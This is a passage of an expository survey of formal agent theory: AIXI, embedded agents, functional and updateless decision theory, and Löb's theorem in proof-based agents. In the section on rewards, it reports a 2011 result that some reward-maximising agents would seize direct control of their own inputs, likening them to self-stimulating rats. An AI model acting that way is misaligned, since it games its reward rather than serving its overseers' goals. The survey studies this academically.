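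Excluding languages as unnatural unless they have short translators to and from some standard language would not rule out many of the bad ones. For ε = 0.01, any program in the standard language needs only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. Someone would also have to choose the standard language. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a natural one by looking for a stable distribution over languages that simulate each other, but no such distribution exists. Keeping the mixture itself out of AIXI's hypotheses doesn't help either. The original proof relied on including it, but Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to the case where it is excluded.

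The underlying problem, as with the levers, is that AIXI explores too little to overcome the influence of its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent with extra exploration built in, approaches optimal behaviour on average in every computable environment, whatever the prior. But it has to take actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this standard of optimality by falling into a trap, because no better action is available once it is there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

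Hutter had suggested that one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction, as statisticians do with Bayesian solutions to simpler problems. That position is still tenable, but it puts AIXI much closer to Savage's theory than Hutter intended, because an agent that bets on absurd beliefs is also doing the best it can by its own prior.

### Worlds that contain the agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how far AIXI is from being computable. They hold that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, meaning that some program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. AIXI is not limit computable, partly because two actions may have exactly the same value. Either would then do, but finding out whether they are tied is too hard. An agent that accepts any action within ε of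 the best can be limit computable, though it is still not computable.

Hutter also designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which competes only with programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl's computing time per cycle is on the order of t × 2^l, so when l is 100, it needs about 10^30 times as long as each program is allowed.

AIXI is thus harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses, so its hypotheses exclude any world in which AIXI itself is running or meets a second AIXI. In such a world, realizability fails and the guarantees about learning no longer apply.

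*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct repair, which other researchers had mostly assumed, without proof, would fail. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside, so they never count as evidence about which program is running. Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as a single sequence, a_1 x_1 a_2 x_2 ..., and applies Solomonoff's predictor to all of it. Hypotheses that predicted the agent's actions well gain weight, so joint AIXI's reasoning resembles evidential decision theory, whereas ordinary AIXI's is closer to causal decision theory.

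Joint AIXI's actions still come from a process that none of its hypotheses can describe. Since it is hard to guarantee anything useful about those actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. In their test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives a reward equal to its action, a pattern that a person would see within a few cycles.

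They prove in Theorem 7 that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct series of rewards shrinks towards zero. At infinitely many points, the model is not nearly certain that the next reward will copy the action. In ordinary AIXI the corresponding probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the short program that copies the action has a fixed weight and is never wrong. Theorem 8 follows from this comparison. Joint AIXI's model can give a series of percepts an arbitrarily small fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI's model gives it, so it lacks the bounded penalty that makes universal prediction attractive.

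Solomonoff's normalisation fixes this problem in some environments. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if the predictor gives 0.6 to one symbol and 0.2 to the other, these become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove in Theorem 11 that with this change, joint AIXI's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

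It is also unknown whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce the damaging sequence of actions, which can't be computable. Theorems 7 and 8 therefore show only that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent would behave badly. Two other variants, reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI, avoid the difficulty by letting the agent's hypotheses cover its own policy.

### From rewards to utilities

AIXI would maximise only the numbers it receives as rewards, even in a world it could model perfectly. MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) describes a 2011 result in which Mark Ring and Orseau showed that some agents of this kind will take direct control of their own inputs. The interviewer compares them to rats that can stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) learns differently, predicting its total reward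 over the next H steps directly instead of using programs to model environments, but it still maximises that total.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts. They require the function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future make very little difference. Without that condition there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent's only utility is 1 − 1/t, which it gets for first taking a certain action at step t. Acting at step 10 is worth 0.9 and at step 100 is worth 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

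Because some programs stop printing, a hypothesis can give some probability to the percepts ending, and the agent needs a utility for that outcome. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies and keeps the utility it has accumulated. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to say that the hypothesis does not specify what comes next. They then value a policy by its lowest expected utility over all the ways of filling in the missing probability.

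The two readings can recommend different actions. In one of their examples, action 1 pays 1 with no risk of ending the interaction, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction before the payment. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^−t. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the ending is read as death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it is read as ignorance, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, the smallest reward in this example.

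When the lowest possible reward is 0, the readings agree, so an ordinary AIXI behaves as if it assumed the worst. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. The ignorance reading has the technical advantage that, under mild conditions, a program can approximate a policy's value from below.

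The new utility functions are more general, but they still apply only to what the agent does and perceives, so they don't solve the problem of the photograph in front of the lens.

### Space-time embedded intelligence

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, give up the separation between agent and environment altogether. They first let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code and memory, while an outside machine still runs the code. This already rules out an agent that does as well as every other agent in all environments, because for each agent some environment pays nothing to that agent and full reward to the rest. They then remove the outside machine, so that the environment itself computes the agent, which is now just a region of the environment's memory. The value of a history is

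V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) × [γ_t × u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)].

Here π_t is the content of the region at time t, ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into π_t, u is the utility and γ_t is a discount for later times. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no max. Once the world is running, its laws determine everything the agent does. The programmers make the only choice, which is to pick the initial program π_1 with the highest value among those up to some maximum length.

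Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 at each step while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge these patterns. It may also drift away from its original cells, until its boundary with the rest of the grid can't be identified exactly.

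This describes an embedded agent far better than AIXI does, but it says very little about how such an agent should think. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework has nothing like AIXI's method of working out the probabilities from observations. In Orseau and Ring's version, whoever selects the initial program has to do all the reasoning, and would need the missing theory of how to think. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), built a version in formal logic in which a naive agent can again put off a task forever. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses a similar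 picture, in which the environment can simulate any algorithm and also simulates the agent.

### AIXI and the seven requirements

AIXI's main advance on Savage's theory is that it can learn without anyone listing the states in advance. It can also predict the results of options it doesn't take, because every program among its hypotheses outputs percepts for any series of actions. These predictions depend on the actions coming from outside the program. If the world contains an exact copy of AIXI, none of the programs can predict what the copy would do. As with Savage's agent, the question of whether to trust a later self doesn't arise for AIXI, because nothing that happens in the environment can alter its policy. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI can't predict that people will give it new sensors or better code.

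## Functional and updateless decision theory

AIXI's way of comparing actions stops working when something has already predicted what the agent will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time examined her earlier and put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would take that box alone.

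The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more.

### Three ways of imagining an act

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and their own functional decision theory (FDT) as versions of one rule, in which an agent who has observed *x* picks the act *a* with the highest expected value *V*. The theories differ only in how the agent imagines doing *a*.

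| Theory | The agent picks the a with the highest | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(V given x and Act = a) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | E(V given x and do(Act = a)) | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | E(V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what in her model of the world, and p for her probability that the opaque box is full. The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the agent sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

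An EDT agent treats her act as evidence about what the opaque box contains. If she takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She therefore takes one box. Because the million is so much larger than the thousand, she would do the same with any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time, as Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

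A CDT agent compares her options by varying only her physical act. The act doesn't causally affect the forecast, so p stays the same whatever she does, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p.

An FDT agent thinks of herself as running a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs and observations and returns an act. She hypothetically sets the function's output and asks what else would be different. The forecast came from a model of the same function, so she imagines it changing along with the act. She arrives at the EDT agent's figures by a method closer to the CDT agent's. The rule refers to itself, because the graph contains a variable for the result of the calculation that uses the graph. This is harmless, since she can use the variable before she knows its value.

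### Difficult cases for evidential and causal agents

Critics of EDT usually cite the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980. In this imaginary case, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which 1% of other people also get. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. If the smokers are exactly the people with the lesion, the expected values under EDT are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with 990,000 for refraining and 11,000 for smoking. An EDT agent therefore refrains, although this does nothing for her health. A CDT agent smokes. So does an FDT agent, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on the output of her decision function. The predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem does depend on it, so she one-boxes there. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had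 argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently choose both to one-box and to smoke.

Ellery Eells defended EDT with the tickle defence. The lesion works by giving people an urge to smoke, and an agent who deliberates can notice the urge before she acts. Suppose that 95% of people with the urge have the lesion, whether or not they smoke, so that in statistical terms the urge screens off the act from the lesion. Once she feels the urge, her chance of cancer is about 94% either way, so EDT recommends smoking for the 1,000.

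Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this. They call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, partly because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so the correlation would vanish. They also note that the same defence can lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because if she already knows her own inclination, acting on it gives her no new evidence about the forecast.

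They prefer a case where self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her only if either she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that she has no termites. But the letter has no effect on the termites. If the prior probability of termites is 1%, someone disposed to pay expects to lose $10,990 in all, compared with $10,000 for someone disposed to refuse. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay.

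CDT has trouble with a story in which an agent meets Death in Damascus, and Death, who has predicted her perfectly, will be in whichever city she chooses tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of 1,000, and she values survival at 1,000,000. If she expects to stay, she thinks Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but as soon as she expects to flee, staying looks better. James Joyce proposes that she settle on a 50.05% probability of staying, at which the options look equally good. Each then seems to be worth 499,500, even though she knows she will die in either city. If someone offers her a truly random coin that even Death can't predict for $1, she turns it down, because by her calculation a real 50% chance of survival is no improvement.

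*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) counts cases of this kind against CDT. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever she goes, saves the 1,000 by staying, and buys the coin if she can. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique based on his referee report for a philosophy journal, replies that most causal decision theorists don't think their theory gets such cases wrong. Still, turning down the coin is hard to defend as a way of getting what one wants.

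### From the lesion to the boxes in small steps

Neal uses the resemblance between the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem to defend CDT. He starts with a lesion that affects how much people want to smoke, then considers one that affects the rule by which they decide, so they may have no urge to notice. He then moves to a simpler, "impersonal" Newcomb problem and finally to the standard one, arguing for the CDT agent's choice at every step. Anyone who would smoke in the first case and take one box in the last has to say which step justifies the change.

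Neal thinks the debate has lasted fifty-seven years because philosophers haven't asked how the predictor works. Using only ordinary statistics, a realistic predictor could sort people into groups, such as philosophy graduate students, and forecast whatever most members of the group have done before. But the participant must not be able to work out the forecast herself. If a student knows that the predictor asked only about her subject, and that nearly all her classmates take two boxes, she can infer that the opaque box is empty, in which case even an EDT agent takes both.

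Neal argues that a predictor with near-perfect accuracy would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation is a conscious person who can't tell that she is simulated. A CDT agent should then take one box, because she may be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box. If she gives this a probability of 1/2 and wants the real participant to have the money, one-boxing gains an expected $500,000 and costs an expected $500.

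### What depends on the output of a function

An FDT agent can answer Neal's challenge by saying that the difference arises when something starts to model her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both are working out 6,288 + 1,048 and one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. But if both calculators happen to be pink, the second would still be pink if the first had been green, because nothing connects their colours.

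To apply FDT, the agent needs a graph that shows every dependence of this kind. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical structure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in their theory, and their formula takes the graph as given.

A fixed function has only one output for a given input. To consider two-boxing, an agent whose function returns "one box" must therefore imagine something as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 having a different sum. This is a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a false mathematical assumption. If FDT agents reasoned that way, they would conclude that after two-boxing the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million,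 and that it would contain a round square. He also doubts that an agent can make such an assumption, remain certain of basic arithmetic, and still have coherent probabilities. If she can't, Joyce's representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares borrow, doesn't apply to their theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about the consequences of conjectures before knowing whether they are true. FDT agents also need to consider only a narrow range of impossibilities, such as how a forecast would change if their own function returned something else. This answer is only partly convincing, because a mathematician with an open conjecture is uncertain and can consider both cases, while an agent that can prove what its own program does is no longer uncertain but still needs to know what the other output would have led to.

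*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes doing without logical counterfactuals. Its agents are uncertain about their own policies and treat their actions as evidence about other agents that work in similar ways. The approach is mathematically well defined, but it is a form of EDT, so it seems to bring back EDT's problem with the termite letter.

Another difficulty is saying when two things run the same function. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of results where ours shows none, and leaves it out where ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator computes something different from ours, but if it means "positive", it computes the same thing in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right, so even when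 the predictor simulates the agent, what FDT recommends depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

He adds that most predictors wouldn't run anything like the agent's function. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. An FDT agent would presumably treat that as a statistical pattern and take both boxes, although one-boxing was supposed to be the theory's great attraction. One could also turn a lesion into a predictor through a series of tiny changes, and one of those changes would flip the choice FDT recommends.

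Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, has suggested that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases. In a comment on the critique, he also argues that the indeterminacy affects rival theories, since EDT has trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove things about their own actions. His position seems reasonable, but it makes the dispute smaller than it first appeared. Neal's realistic predictors work much like the one that knows only about Scots, so FDT and CDT agents would both take two boxes in his scenarios, and both would take one box when the predictor simulates the participant. The remaining disagreement is mostly about agents who can already see what the predictor has done.

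### Paying a known cost

Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and that the predictor put $1 million in the second box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. The agent sees the million. EDT and CDT agents take both boxes, because they already know what the boxes contain. An FDT agent takes only the second. She uses what she sees only to identify which output she is choosing, namely what her decision function returns on seeing a full box, and not to rule out worlds where the box is empty. If that output is "one box", she expects about $990,000, and if it is "both", she expects at most $11,000.

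Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a problem of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, which the driver can judge with 99% accuracy. EDT and CDT agents would have no reason to pay once they were in the city, so the driver leaves them behind. Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent with two full boxes should take both, although the problems have the same structure.

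FDT agents also refuse blackmail. In one example, giving in costs $1,000, refusing costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer targets only people he predicts will pay. If he wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, a refuser expects to lose $900, which is less than the $1,000 for giving in. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays.

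Schwarz finds this "insane". He describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and who knows that nobody will ever be able to learn from her example. He thinks she should pay, and that it is irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also suggests that CDT agents could instead be made to resist blackmail by giving them enough pride to prefer ruin to submission.

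MacAskill gives a harsher example, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and would have put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it had predicted Right. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

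Demski replies that one should judge the choice by the probabilities that went into setting up the problem. Someone disposed to take Left saves $100 in all but one case in 10^24, so in advance this is the better disposition unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents would come to face it, and that MacAskill's story starts after something almost impossible has happened.

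Another commenter points out that much depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the agent can follow the policy "Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is", which keeps the $100 and avoids the fire. If the simulated agent saw a bomb too, anyone looking at the bomb may be the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself then has a reason to take Right, because her choice matters to her only if she is real.

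These replies show that an FDT agent follows a consistent plan, but they don't give the person in front of the bomb a reason to care how the plan would have gone in worlds she knows are not hers.

### Choosing a policy before observing anything

Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes that concern for other worlds its basic principle. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. An ordinary Bayesian agent would first use X to work out which world it is in. Dai's agent instead keeps its original probabilities and chooses the output for input X that would be best across all the worlds it initially considered.

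McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out two versions. In UDT1, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received. In UDT1.1, it chooses a complete policy, from every possible input to an output, and then looks up its own case. Roughly, the policy is

π* = arg max_π Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π),

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens there if every instance of the agent follows π. The second version helps when copies have to coordinate. Suppose one copy receives the input 1 and another the input 2, and both win a prize if one prints A and the other prints B. Neither letter is better than the other for a copy that considers only its own input, but an agent choosing a whole policy can simply assign A to 1 and B to 2.

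The best-known test of updatelessness is counterfactual mugging, which Demski and Garrabrant credit to Vladimir Nesov. A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Paying is still the better policy with an imperfect Omega, as long as its predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

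When the coin lands tails, EDT and CDT agents keep their $100, because they have learned that they are in the world where paying brings nothing. An updateless agent pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises the agent to think "You're all your copies at once", so that the $100 is the price of the prize for heads.

The appeal of this approach is that the agent is dynamically consistent, meaning it never wants to depart later from the plan that looked best at the start. EDT and CDT agents are not, so before the toss both would pay for a device that forced them to hand over the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent able to rewrite its own code would make itself one-box in future Newcomb problems, but would still two-box wherever the predictor had already made its prediction. They think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if, by its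 own standards, the agents using it should replace it.

Causal decision theorists can answer that the ability to bind oneself is useful, and that a theory is not at fault if its followers do badly without it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued this way in 2004 about people whose individually sensible choices add up to disaster. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) reports a different objection from Arif Ahmed. The case for two-boxing rests on the principle that one shouldn't choose an act one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate.

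A more conciliatory essay, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, keeps the updateless recommendations but describes them as cooperation with one's past self. This makes the recommendations sound less strange. It also shows where a critic can object, by asking why she should honour a deal she never made.

### Which prior, and how far back?

UDT agents maximise expected utility according to a prior, so their choices depend on which prior they use. MacAskill gives the example of once believing he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasting both and finding that he prefers hummus. He says that avocado is still the better choice judged by his old beliefs, which is absurd. Demski replies that an updateless agent evaluates policies. Even by the old beliefs, "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "always eat avocado", so the agent orders hummus. In most situations,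 following the best policy amounts to ordinary learning from experience. The two differ when somebody's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in situations other than the one she is in.

That resolves the sandwich example, but it leaves open how early the agent's prior should be. Suppose that Omega's coin turns out to have two tails. Paying is worth $4,950 by the agent's beliefs before she learned this and −$100 by her beliefs just afterwards, so she pays only if she uses the earlier prior. If she went back as far as possible, her prior would predate all her evidence, and she would make payments for the sake of worlds that a moment's observation would have ruled out. An artificial agent might have a definite starting point in the prior that its programmers gave it, but a person has none. The difficulty is worse if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because learned beliefs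 about mathematics are hard to reconcile with updatelessness.

Dai himself has become more doubtful. In 2023 he published a list of open problems titled *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. One is that UDT can't represent the special concern people seem to have for themselves, as the selfish person in front of the bomb does, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and contains no marker for "me". Another is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and treat its similarity to others as a mathematical question. Humans can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about such similarities. A third is how to define logical counterfactuals, and whether the right definition would lead to sensible decisions. As far as Dai knew, none had a definitive solution, and most were "wide open".

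A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also chooses policies.

### Can earnings settle the dispute?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its agents get more of what they want. They ask whether anyone would hide a textbook on the "correct" theory from a beloved daughter for fear that she would believe it and do worse. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem show why this argument fails to persuade their opponents.

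| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average with a 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers do better in the last column, and two-boxers do better in the other two. Comparing the averages lets the contents of the box vary with the type of person, while comparing people who face the same boxes holds the contents fixed. The theories differ on whether to hold them fixed. Causal decision theorists therefore say that the predictor rewards irrationality, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the causal theorists have restated their own theory as a standard of success.

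Yudkowsky and Soares try to break the deadlock by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. This rules out a mind-reader who punishes everyone who follows FDT. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on a box whose contents the agent can't affect. FDT wins reliably only if "depends" is understood in FDT's own sense. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a formal definition of fairness. They describe a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would. The rules refer only to behaviour, yet that agent always loses and others may win.

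MacAskill distinguishes the question of which act is right from the question of which decision procedure it is best to follow, or which kind of person it is best to be. He thinks CDT can answer both. A CDT agent may judge that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and also that it is better to be someone who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person she is. He doubts that any of the three theories is the best procedure to follow, because no brain could carry out their calculations at every moment and simple rules of thumb would do better.

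Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticizes philosophers for claiming that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes to describe decision problems with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random term. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, separate equations determine whether a person has the lesion, whether she smokes, whether she gets cancer, and how happy she is. An agent is one set of values for the random terms. Sjölander adds a variable for the agent's own model of the world and another for the theory she follows, which separates what she believes from what is true. He measures a theory's performance by the average utility that would result if some intervention, such as education or a policy, made everyone in a population follow it.

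He then defends a "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to maximise her estimate of how an act would affect her own utility, and proves that it is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. Suppose that smoking would raise the utility of 60% of people by 10 and lower that of the rest by 10. If everyone acts on the average effect, which is positive, everyone smokes and the average gain is 2. If everyone knows how smoking would affect her and acts on that, only the 60% smoke and the average gain is 6. Many causal decision theorists would reply that they already tell agents to use everything they know about themselves. Neal's formula for CDT, for example, includes the agent's background information.

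An explicit measure is an improvement, but someone still has to choose it. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends heavily on when the intervention happens. People who learn to take one box before the predictor examines them average $990,000, while those who learn it afterwards each lose $1,000. The mix of the population also matters. In one of Dai's puzzles, a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents is paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell who is who. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000, mutual defection pays each $1,000, and a defector gets $1,001,000 from a cooperator who gets nothing. If 95% are UDT agents who cooperate, they average $950,000, while the CDT agents defect and average $951,000.

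Comparing earnings can therefore settle an engineering question, once someone has specified the environment, when the agent adopts the theory, and whose results count. A programmer whose system will face accurate predictors after it is built has a strong case for using something like FDT, and a CDT agent in the programmer's position would agree. It doesn't follow that a person already looking at two full boxes should leave $1,000 behind. That conclusion also requires the premise that a rational act is whatever the best disposition would produce, which comparing earnings can't establish.

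### What FDT and UDT add to the model of an agent

Of the seven requirements, these theories help most with trust in later versions of oneself. An updateless agent has no motive to rewrite its decision rule, as long as its successors keep the same prior and goals. Its goals can also concern the whole history of the world, as in Savage's theory, though this leaves out ordinary selfishness.

To evaluate options it doesn't take, an FDT agent needs to know how the world depends on the output of its decision function, but FDT doesn't supply that knowledge. This also makes FDT less useful to agents that have to reason about others who predict them, because someone must first decide, without help from the theory, which of those others count as running the same function. Neither FDT nor updateless decision theory explains how to reason with limited computing power or how to learn in a world too large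 to model. An ideal agent can meet the standard of doing best according to the prior, but that standard, like Savage's axioms and AIXI's universal mixture, is only as good as the prior.

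## Agents that choose by proving theorems about themselves

Functional decision theory leaves open how an agent could find out what depends on its decision. A program that has the source code of its world, including its own, can try to prove the answer by searching for theorems of the form "if I do this, I get that". It then takes the action with the best result. This is about the simplest embedded agent fully specified so far, so researchers can work out exactly what it will do. It often does something absurd, nearly always because of Löb's theorem.

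### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved the theorem in 1955. Take a formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic, which is strong enough to express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "S contains a proof of P". Löb's theorem is then:

If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can also prove, even though □P → P just means that P is true if S can prove it. For example, if S could prove □P → P where P is "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. No consistent system of this kind can therefore prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

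The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that S proves □P → P. If S proves L, it also proves that L is provable, and together these imply P. So if L is provable, P is provable, and then P is true by the assumption. This argument can be carried out in S, so S proves "if L is provable, then P". That sentence is equivalent to L, so S proves L, and therefore P.

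This matters for agents because a program that acts on proofs can make a statement true by finding a proof of it.

### The five-and-ten problem

The choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, which earlier led to dividing zero by zero, causes worse trouble for an agent that relies on proofs. Demski and Garrabrant write the world and an agent that cares only about money as two short programs, U and A, which can refer to each other's code. In slightly condensed form, they are:

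```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5

A():  spend some time searching for a proof of a sentence
      "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y"
      with x > y, where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
      if the search finds one, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

The agent takes the five only if it can prove that the five is better. This rule can fail even though the ten is better. The failure involves the sentence P: "A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 0."

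1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the search is long enough to reach it.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P starts from a false assumption. In formal logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true whatever comes after it.
5. Both halves of P are therefore true. This argument uses nothing but the two programs, so the agent's formal system can reproduce it, and it proves □P → P.
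6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's argument a spurious proof, although every step is valid and the agent never believes anything false. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true only because the agent won't take the ten. "If I take the ten, I get ten" and "If I take the ten, I get a million" are true for the same reason. An if-then statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it gives no information about an action the agent doesn't take. To choose well, the agent needs to know what it would get if it took the ten. This is a logical counterfactual, which functional decision theory also relies on.

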